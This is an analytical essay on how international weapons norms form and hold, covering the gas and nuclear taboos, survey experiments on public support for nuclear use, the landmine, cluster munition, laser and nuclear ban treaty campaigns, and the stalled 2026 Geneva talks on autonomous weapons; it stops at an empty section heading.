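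After the war, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare did much to frighten the American and British publics about gas. They exaggerated what new gases could do because they wanted tariffs on chemicals and money for the armies' gas departments. Opponents of gas were making equally alarming claims and had no reason to correct the exaggerations. The scare backfired on the lobbyists by reviving interest in a ban.

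At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban on first use anyway. He was ready to settle for less if he met stiff opposition, but met none. The delegates thought they were repeating earlier promises, and the ban still let their countries prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has been the main reference point for the norm ever since.

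It is hard to find a successful norm entrepreneur in this story other than Hughes. The people who did most to put gas on the agenda wanted their governments to spend more on it.

The stigma against gas took decades to harden. When the US Senate considered the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would force Americans to shoot and bayonet enemies they could have blinded for an hour. Later governments that used gas, such as Italy in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Iraq in the 1980s, did not claim that it was humane. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Because the norm had developed among states that considered themselves civilised, it was easier to break against anyone they placed outside that group.

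Historians usually give three reasons why the main powers did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Both sides threatened to retaliate, governments and publics abhorred gas, and armies were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies were unready partly because of the abhorrence. They also point out that fear of retaliation did not prevent the firebombing of cities, which leaves unexplained why it prevented the use of gas. Their best example is the Pacific, where the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves, even though gas would have been extremely effective and there was no threat of retaliation in kind.

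Gas depends on the wind and burdens an army's supply lines. But military establishments often rated it favourably, so these drawbacks can't be the whole explanation.

### From Hiroshima to a "weapon of mass destruction"

Nuclear weapons carried no particular stigma at first. Tannenwald cites a survey from shortly after the war in which about 86 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The air force planned to use the new bomb on enemy cities in any future war.

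The Franck Report suggested in June 1945 that public opinion might make the atomic bomb as unusable as poison gas. Some officials soon began to worry about this comparison. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, General Leslie Groves and the War Department tried to play them down, apparently because radiation made the bomb look like a chemical weapon.

Harry Truman, who had ordered the bombings, did more than most to establish the atomic bomb as different from other weapons. The day after Nagasaki he halted further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. He later gave a civilian commission custody of the bombs and reserved the decision to use them for the president. He explained that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

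The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" also has official origins. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush drafted a statement for the American, British and Canadian governments that called for eliminating atomic weapons and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". He later said that these other weapons were mainly germ weapons. The United Nations General Assembly used the same words in its first resolution, and in 1948 a UN commission defined the category to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. Later American officials spent years trying to undo this category, which their predecessors had helped create.

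### Dulles's campaign

John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state in 1953, called the line between nuclear and conventional weapons a "false distinction". That March, he and President Dwight Eisenhower agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using nuclear weapons. They wanted to do this because small "tactical" nuclear weapons for the battlefield looked cheaper than large armies, and because threats to use them would deter nobody unless people believed them.

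The US government worked on military plans and public opinion at the same time. In October 1953 the National Security Council decided that nuclear weapons should be as available for use as other munitions. In December 1954 NATO, the Western military alliance, adopted a policy of using tactical nuclear weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack. Meanwhile Dulles argued in speeches and press conferences that atomic weapons continued an old trend towards greater destructive power, and gave the Allied bombing of German cities as an example. In a 1957 article he wrote that new designs could largely confine the blast and radiation to the target. Besides making these arguments, the government kept peace groups under surveillance and suppressed information about radiation.

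The planners succeeded, but the public campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars. He said that if the United States used them, people would see it as a ruthless military power, as they had once seen Germany. Eisenhower estimated in 1958 that two thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed the policy. Neither man shared the taboo, and Dulles still expected it to fade.

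This is some of the best evidence that the norm was real. Dulles and Eisenhower complained about it privately to colleagues, and had no obvious reason to invent a constraint they disliked. It also shows a well-funded attempt at persuasion failing, which the records of successful norms rarely include. But Dulles was trying to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary while hydrogen bomb tests were spreading fallout around the world, so he would have struggled even if nobody had organised against him.

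### How much of it did campaigners plan?

Mass protest against nuclear weapons began in 1954, after the Bravo test. By then the UN had defined weapons of mass destruction and Truman had fought most of the Korean War without using an atomic bomb. The protest movement therefore can't explain how the taboo began.

One large campaign did come earlier, in 1950, when the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb. Some 500 million people signed it. The Soviet Union had a larger conventional army than the West and relied less on nuclear weapons, so a stigma on them would mostly hurt its rival. Tannenwald thinks this propaganda worked partly because Western campaigners and developing countries were saying similar things for their own reasons, which made it harder for American leaders to dismiss.

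The protesters set out to stigmatise the bomb. By talking about its effects on health as well as its explosive power, they made it seem more like a poison. From the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters they opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most of their leaders took that view. Countries outside the two Cold War blocs took up the cause in 1961, when they began passing UN resolutions that equated nuclear use with crimes against humanity.

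Campaigners later helped to maintain the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 1977–78 they mobilised opposition to the neutron bomb, a small warhead that produced more radiation but less blast and heat, and President Jimmy Carter shelved it. The bomb was hardly more inhumane than the huge warheads already in the arsenal, but critics feared it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable.

Tannenwald also suggests that luck may have played a part, and that the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. On her evidence, campaigners strengthened and defended a distinction that officials and diplomats had already begun to draw, often for other reasons.

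### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, tests her account on wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons with little fear of nuclear retaliation. If only material factors mattered, officials should have discussed targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo mattered, they should also have discussed the political damage from breaking it, or said that using the weapons would simply be wrong.

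After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the Joint Chiefs gave practical reasons against using atomic bombs. They said that the stockpile was small and Europe might need it, that Korea had few useful targets, and that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Other officers thought there were plenty of targets. A State Department official warned that even if the bomb did no more damage than ordinary weapons, the world regarded it as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

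Tannenwald suggests that the practical objections may have resulted partly from the stigma, since Truman's reluctance had slowed planning for battlefield use. This is possible but hard to test, because evidence for the rival explanation then becomes evidence for hers.

The taboo looks weaker under Eisenhower. The United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons by 1953, and the National Security Council discussed using them in Korea seven times that spring. On 31 March Dulles admitted that the United States could not use one "in the present state of world opinion". In May the council nonetheless approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including with nuclear weapons, if the truce talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo kept officials from resorting to the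 weapons casually and gave them more time, and the records don't support a stronger claim.

Vietnam is a harder test, because the United States lost the war. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed North Vietnam's bridges, ports and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. He recalled very little fear that China or the Soviet Union would respond with nuclear weapons. But officials did worry that China might enter the war, which gave them a practical reason for restraint as well.

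The most convincing evidence of a nuclear taboo in the Johnson years comes from documents in which officials barely discuss using the weapons. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the Vietnam War. The last, which he marked "virtually unthinkable", was to use small nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in the southern part of North Vietnam. At a meeting in March 1968, officials and elder statesmen also called atomic weapons unthinkable, with no sign of a debate.

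Samuel Cohen was a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. In 1965, he tried to change minds at the State Department by describing hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to launch metal projectiles or a conventional payload, so only conventional effects would reach the target. In one version, the explosion would take place in the United States. His audience rejected every version. This account comes from Cohen's memoirs, but it is a good test of the bright line between nuclear and conventional weapons, because neither radiation nor a higher death toll at the target could explain the objection.

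Richard Nixon did not share these scruples and, like Eisenhower, saw the taboo as something other people believed in. In 1969 his staff planned an escalation called Duck Hook, which may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes, and he cancelled it after huge protests that October. He later wrote that using nuclear weapons or bombing the dikes would have caused an uproar that damaged his foreign policy everywhere.

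By the 1991 Gulf War, officials were defending the taboo themselves. When Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked General Colin Powell about nuclear options, Powell answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." President George H. W. Bush decided privately that the United States would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons, although his government hinted in public that it might. The war is still a weak test of the taboo, because the coalition was winning easily without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because nuclear weapons had become so hard to use. She may be right, but by that reasoning almost any case of non-use would support her argument.

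The evidence also has a gap on the Cuban missile crisis. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly praised the archival work in the book that grew out of this research but noted that the book mentions the crisis only very briefly.

### Deterrence, tradition or taboo?

Deterrence best explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once both could retaliate. It can't explain why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, or why Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982. Argentina had attacked a nuclear power's territory, as if it knew Britain would not use the weapons.

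T. V. Paul, another political scientist, also wrote about a nuclear taboo in the 1990s, but in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) he preferred the weaker word "tradition". Nuclear powers still plan to use the weapons and most refuse to rule out using them first, which suggests that they don't consider it unthinkable. Paul argues that leaders hold back because the effects would be terrible, their country's reputation would suffer and they don't want to set a precedent. Scott Sagan, a specialist on nuclear weapons, similarly argues for calling non-use a tradition based on prudence.

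The two views differ most over what would happen if somebody broke the rule. A tradition based on precedent would probably collapse, because other countries would feel free to do the same. A taboo might survive or even grow stronger, as the taboo on child abuse did after the scandals in the Catholic Church. Tannenwald, who makes this comparison, concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile, because a nuclear attack would be public, there are few states to uphold the norm, and even limited use might legitimise further use.

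Most senior officials under Johnson and George H. W. Bush hardly considered using nuclear weapons, so the word taboo fits them. It plainly doesn't fit Eisenhower or Nixon, who are better explained by Paul's account. Campaigners would still have a large role under that account, because using a weapon damages a country's reputation only if other people condemn it. Dulles had to worry about foreign opinion because many foreigners had come to see the bomb as different from other weapons.

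The evidence outside the United States is thinner. Tannenwald cites the historian Avner Cohen, who found that Israeli leaders were reluctant, partly for moral reasons, to consider nuclear weapons in the wars of 1967 and 1973. India promised in 1999 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan, with weaker conventional forces, refused to make the same promise. Russia dropped the Soviet no-first-use pledge in 1993. The countries that expected to need the weapons were less willing to renounce first use, as Paul would predict.

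### What the public tells survey researchers

Since 2013, researchers have tested whether ordinary people hold the taboo, with unsettling results. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story about terrorists building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either was expected to kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on which version a respondent was randomly assigned.

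About 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both strikes were equally likely to work, and about half preferred it when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness. The roughly four in five who avoided the nuclear strike when it offered no advantage do suggest some aversion, but if the taboo were real, a better chance of success should not raise support so much.

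In 2017 Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a harsher test, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In their story, Iran attacks an American ship and the United States invades. The president can continue the invasion and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city and killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent of the Americans surveyed preferred the bomb. When the expected number of civilian deaths rose to two million, about 48 per cent still preferred it, and nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president used it.

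Sagan and Valentino later ran similar experiments with Janina Dill in Britain, France, Israel and the United States, and did not find that Americans were unusual. In experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz (2024) varied which country used the weapon. In a summary for Lawfare, he reports that support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent even when a foreign country carried out the attack, and that people were no less willing to support an ally or partner than their own government. American planners had long assumed otherwise. In NSC-68, a major policy paper of 1950, they expected foreigners to doubt the justice of a nuclear war more than Americans would. If Schwartz's results hold in a real war, allied opinion would restrain a president less than it restrained Dulles. However, none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons.

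*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, published in June 2026, reports online experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of the Iran story to study why people answer as they do. The experiments examined mental shortcuts such as psychic numbing, the tendency for people's concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Psychic numbing could help explain why support in the 2017 study fell so little when deaths rose twentyfold. The researchers found no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war. Answers depended heavily on context, ways of thinking and individual differences, and the researchers warn against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would avoid using the weapons.

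### Are leaders more cautious than the public?

The best evidence on elites outside real crises comes from war games. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied declassified records of 26 games that American policymakers and military officers played between 1958 and 1972. In a 2018 article, he reported that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none, which deterrence alone can't explain. But the players knew far more than survey respondents about what could go wrong, so their caution may not have been moral.

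The games took place in the years when Tannenwald thinks the taboo was taking hold, and their players resemble the officials she studied. The games don't show what leaders in Washington would do today, let alone leaders in Moscow or Islamabad. Pauly's players also argued with colleagues for hours or days, while most survey respondents decide alone in a few minutes. Some of the gap between elites and the public may therefore come from this difference in format.

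A survey experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a story, so it can show whether changing one fact changes their answers. *Atomic Aversion* is strong evidence that effectiveness matters to Americans' stated preferences. But the percentages are a poor forecast of a real crisis, because the stories give respondents exact odds and reliable casualty figures, which no president has, and no one dies as a result of their answers. Washington Monthly pointed out that the Joint Chiefs in the 2017 story offer no opinion, whereas foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal. One of the researchers told the magazine that he would not apply the findings directly to North Korea, which could retaliate.

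Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that such scenarios leave out real political stakes. They ran an experiment before the 2016 US presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. That brings party loyalty into the test, but respondents still weren't deciding whether to use a weapon.

Despite these limits, the survey evidence still counts against a strong public taboo. Most people would refuse to endorse incest or cannibalism even in a made-up story, and if the nuclear taboo were deeply held, they would refuse to endorse nuclear use in one too. But the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the taboo can restrain a leader who merely expects outrage. Dulles and Nixon both held back partly because of the reaction they expected. A president who had read the 2017 survey might expect less outrage.

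## Treaty campaigns by non-governmental groups and smaller states

The stigma on nuclear weapons grew for decades without a treaty banning them. In the 1990s, non-governmental organisations and mid-sized governments tried to write bans first, without the great powers if necessary, hoping that the stigma of breaking them would restrain countries that had refused to sign.

Most of these campaigns began at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement under which governments meet in Geneva to negotiate protocols on particular weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Campaigners therefore had to either persuade every major military power or seek a treaty in another forum.

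### The campaign against landmines

Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Several cleared mines or treated people injured by mines. More than a thousand groups eventually joined the campaign.

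Soldiers at the time saw antipersonnel mines, which explode when somebody steps on them or touches a tripwire, as a cheap and legal way to protect a position. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe how campaigners replaced this military view with a humanitarian one. The campaigners used data from field hospitals to show how many people mines were injuring, and photographs to show who those people were. They also counted the cost of unusable farmland and lifelong medical care. Keck and Sikkink expected this sort of cause to spread, but Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

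Generals could still argue that they needed mines. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) challenged this claim in a study, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, reviewed 26 conflicts for the study and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed his conclusions. The same year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, published an open letter asking President Bill Clinton to support a ban.

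The ICRC was trying to change a belief about what anti-personnel mines were good for, which is persuasion in the strict sense. The simplest rival explanation is that armies gave up a weapon they didn't need. Both explanations are probably right, but low military value can't explain the timing by itself, because more than 50 countries had produced these mines and few had shown any sign of stopping before the campaign began.

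Governments reviewed the CCW's rules on mines in 1995 and 1996 and restricted the weapons but did not ban them. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised most delegates by inviting them back within fourteen months to sign a complete ban.

The rules of the Ottawa process greatly affected the outcome. Only governments that openly supported a ban could participate fully, while others could observe, and delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. It could have held up the treaty in Geneva until it got them, but the other delegations in Oslo refused, and the United States withdrew. That December, 122 governments signed the treaty.

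Elections also helped. The British and French decisions that may have set off the cascade of signatures came within weeks after elections that changed the governing party. A new government can adopt a campaign's position without having to admit that it was wrong before.

### What the landmine treaty changed

More than 160 states have joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. About a dozen countries still make antipersonnel mines or reserve the right to. Open trade in these mines between governments had almost stopped by the late 1990s.

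The casualty figures are harder to interpret. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. These totals include victims of unexploded shells and home-made mines, and researchers miss many cases during wars. Much of the early fall came from the end of several wars and from money for clearance, which the campaign had helped to raise. The later rise came largely from new fighting in countries such as Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar, where the treaty had little influence on the people laying the mines.

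The United States is a useful test of whether the norm restrained a country outside the treaty. Congress stopped exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. American forces have laid hardly any since the 1991 Gulf War, although they fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the government stopped producing them in 1997. President Barack Obama ruled out using them anywhere except Korea in 2014. Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, Joe Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

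Some scholars argue that the treaty exerts a social pressure that leads even non-members to comply. The American record partly supports them, because three administrations argued over a rule the country had never accepted. But the United States showed restraint while its forces had little use for mines, and abandoned it when an ally under attack wanted them. Several European members have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. The campaign succeeded partly by persuading governments that mines were nearly useless, so its gains were vulnerable to a war that changed their minds.

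### Cluster munitions in 2008

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. Campaigners called these unexploded bomblets "de facto landmines" to make it awkward for governments that had banned landmines to defend cluster munitions.

They also challenged military claims again. Manufacturers said that fewer than one per cent of M85s, a modern Israeli bomblet, would fail to explode. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian researchers and a British bomb disposal expert examined what was left on the ground and put the failure rate at around ten per cent. This weakened the case of governments that had hoped to ban only the older, less reliable models.

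The diplomacy also followed the same course. Only 25 states supported a declaration on cluster munitions at the CCW's review conference in November 2006, and Rosert and Sauer report fears that too few states would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate outside the CCW. In February 2007, 46 governments agreed in Oslo to conclude a treaty by the end of the following year. Britain tried to keep some of its cluster munitions until Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave them up in the last days of the talks in Dublin. In December 2008, 94 states signed the treaty.

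The United States, Russia and China did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023. The treaty still led several NATO armies to destroy large stocks. It restrained non-members less than the landmine ban did, probably because artillery officers had a higher opinion of cluster munitions.

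### Blinding lasers, banned before use

The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded inside the consensus forum, before any army had fielded the weapon on a large scale. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A stronger beam can destroy the sensors on a tank, but it can also permanently blind a soldier looking through a sight. Rosert and Sauer report that armed forces in roughly thirty countries had taken an interest in military lasers, so governments were banning something that some militaries wanted.

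Diplomats first discussed blinding laser weapons in the 1970s, under the heading of future weapons, but made no progress because napalm seemed more urgent. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue again in 1986. The ICRC then held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. Unlike the landmine campaign, it didn't shame governments in public. Supporters of a ban had to answer the objection that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. They argued that the injury was permanent and untreatable, that people already dreaded it, and that societies would have to support the blinded veterans.

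The United States went from opposing a ban on blinding laser weapons to leading support for it, and adopted a national policy against using them. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, while the American and British delegations wanted to ban only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The American and British delegations prevailed in a closed meeting. Governments adopted the protocol in October 1995, and armies kept their rangefinders, target designators and anti-sensor lasers.

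Blinding lasers remain the only weapon that the CCW has banned outright. No army is known to have used them widely since the ban, although nobody can say how many would have done so without it.

Acting early helps because a government that has not yet bought a weapon has no stockpile or trained units to defend. But the 1899 ban on gas shells also came early, and it failed. The laser ban differed because the strongest military power had examined the weapon closely and decided it could do without it. The protocol also required the United States to give up very little, as the 1963 test ban had.

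### The nuclear ban that no nuclear power joined

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, applied the landmine campaign's method to the weapons that nuclear states value most. It shifted the discussion from deterrence to what a nuclear explosion does to people, and governments held three conferences on that subject in 2013 and 2014. Its supporters then went to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority is enough to start negotiations.

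On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 members, none of which had nuclear weapons to give up when they joined.

Officials in nuclear-armed states took the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons seriously. In 2016 the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against opening negotiations, and in 2020 it wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty and asked them to withdraw. This is good evidence that American officials expected the treaty to do some harm to their policy. But nobody has shown that the treaty changed a decision about building, deploying or using a nuclear weapon.

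In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons tested how well official counter-arguments persuade the public. They surveyed 1,333 people in Japan, whose government has refused to join the treaty. About 75 per cent supported joining and 18 per cent opposed it. The researchers gave some respondents policy arguments against the treaty and exposed some to social pressure. Both could shift opinion, but the researchers thought it unlikely that the government could eliminate majority support this way.

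Their American study, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), surveyed 1,219 people and used arguments the US government had made. About 65 per cent of the baseline group wanted to join the treaty. Hostile official messages could reduce support, as could information about what other people thought. People in such experiments read one side's message and answer immediately, so the studies probably overstate how much a government could reduce support when campaigners respond.

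The Japanese result weakens the campaigners' case more than their opponents'. Japan is a democracy whose people have more reason than any other to hate nuclear weapons, and three quarters of the public agreed with the campaigners, but the government still did not sign the treaty. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and its leaders had no substitute for them. Landmine campaigners could tell generals that they would lose almost nothing by giving up mines, but no one could honestly tell Japanese leaders the same about the American nuclear guarantee.

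### Autonomous weapons, from 2013 to the Geneva conference

The campaign whose slow start Carpenter described brought the issue of autonomous weapons to the United Nations in 2013. The CCW held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, which has met since 2017. The group could discuss and report on the subject but had no authority to negotiate a treaty.

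Support for the campaign grew a great deal. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 CCW members that backed its demand for a ban in 2020, nearly all in the Global South. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the campaign, Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. Other reports give a figure of more than 100.

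The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that AI-assisted weapons were already being used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked governments to start negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026.

The United States and Russia weakened the experts' draft two months before the conference. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. In a closed meeting on the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats deleted requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably. They also removed a provision for humans to review AI-chosen targets before an attack. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations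 could not keep up with the changes.

Tan also reports a likely motive on the American side. In June, Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, which contained several provisions similar to those the diplomats removed. This gave the US government a reason to keep such provisions out of an international text while it rewrote its own rules.

On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate on autonomous weapons, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

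The conference opened on 16 November. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he records how the wording changed.

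A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the proposal's main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the chair proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody in the room seemed to understand the term. That night, supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

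At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer specified that the instrument would be binding. Løvold reports that Russia objected even to this, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

| Stage in 2026 | What supporters wanted | Who objected | Result |
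|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, September | Predictable and reliable weapons; human review of targets | United States and Russia | Deleted |
| 16 November | An agreed agenda | Russia | First day disrupted |
| 17–20 November | Negotiations on a binding protocol | United States and Russia; Israel also opposed binding rules | Legal force left undecided |
| Early on 21 November | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" | Russia, reportedly | Replaced or dropped |

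The result gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument by consensus. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but allowed that people might see the glass as half empty.

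Russia and the United States behaved differently at the end of the talks, though most reports blame them together. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in bad faith, while the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, found no Russian response in that report. If Russia had given way at two in the morning, the conference would have agreed to negotiate, but without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. The American preference for voluntary rules would have prevented a treaty mandate even without Russian obstruction.

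The size of the majority is also uncertain. France and Germany were among the 50 states that had called for a strict mandate in October. But according to the Guardian's account of the conference, they resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Perhaps they changed their position, or perhaps they were willing to negotiate a protocol but not to commit to one. Either way, some of the 98 would probably not sign a strong treaty now.

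### Does the landmine method fit?

Rosert and Sauer argued in 2020 that the campaign against autonomous weapons was copying its predecessors too closely. People can photograph a landmine and recognise the injury it causes, whereas autonomy is a function that software can add to almost any weapon and switch on for part of a mission. A drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one flown remotely by a pilot. This makes it hard to define clearly what to stigmatise.

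Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign's main legal argument, that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, might fail if machines could one day do it as well as people. They recommended arguing instead that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They wanted a treaty to require human control instead of banning a category of weapon.

The Geneva conference supports only part of this. Support more than tripled in six years despite the poor fit, so an abstract subject did not stop governments from joining. The recommended remedy also met resistance. In September, United States diplomats helped delete a requirement for human review of targets, yet in November the United States said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. Governments that want these weapons can endorse human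 control in principle while refusing to make it an obligation.

The failure in Geneva does not show that the campaign chose the wrong method. The landmine campaign, with its photographs and simple message, also failed to get a ban from the CCW. A government that wants to keep a weapon can veto a ban there, however well campaigners frame their case.

Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW in 2020, because the campaign had too few states and no leader like Canada or Norway. They suggested challenging the consensus rule from within, since the convention does not strictly require consensus. Much of their reason for staying has since disappeared. The 98 supporting states are about half the members of the United Nations, well above the one third at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms reach a tipping point. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand joined Brazil, Mexico and Panama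 in proposing negotiations, the kind of alliance between Western states and the Global South that Rosert and Sauer had found missing. A majority vote inside the CCW would also achieve less than it seems to, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and Russia could refuse.

Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition and nuclear treaties, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, which is realistic given that the Ottawa process took 14 months. The cluster munition campaign also moved out of the CCW, with a much smaller group of supporters.

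It is less clear how such a treaty would affect countries that stayed out. Their restraint over landmines depended on the weapon having little military value and on others being able to see a breach. Neither condition holds for autonomous weapons. Armies at war are buying drones as fast as factories can make them, and software that finds its own target still works when the enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. If a non-member switched on that function, outsiders might not be able to prove it, and without proof, campaigners can hardly shame its government. Rosert and Sauer's point about fit is therefore stronger as a warning about what happens after a treaty than as an explanation of why there isn't one.

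Even without the major powers, a treaty against autonomous weapons could achieve more than the nuclear ban has. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas dozens could build or buy armed drones that choose their own targets. If 90 of them renounced such weapons, the treaty would restrain many potential users and leave manufacturers with fewer customers. It would not control the American, Russian or Israeli programmes, and China's position is uncertain. China was among the governments that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol in Geneva, but it never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties and might not join the others in negotiating outside the Geneva forum, which works by consensus.

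Hesitant governments now have an easy reason to wait, because the experts' mandate runs until the end of 2028. Canada and Norway each acted within months of failed talks in Geneva. A government that wants to do the same for autonomous weapons would have to ask others to give up on talks they have just agreed to extend.

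## Secret programmes, violations and withdrawals

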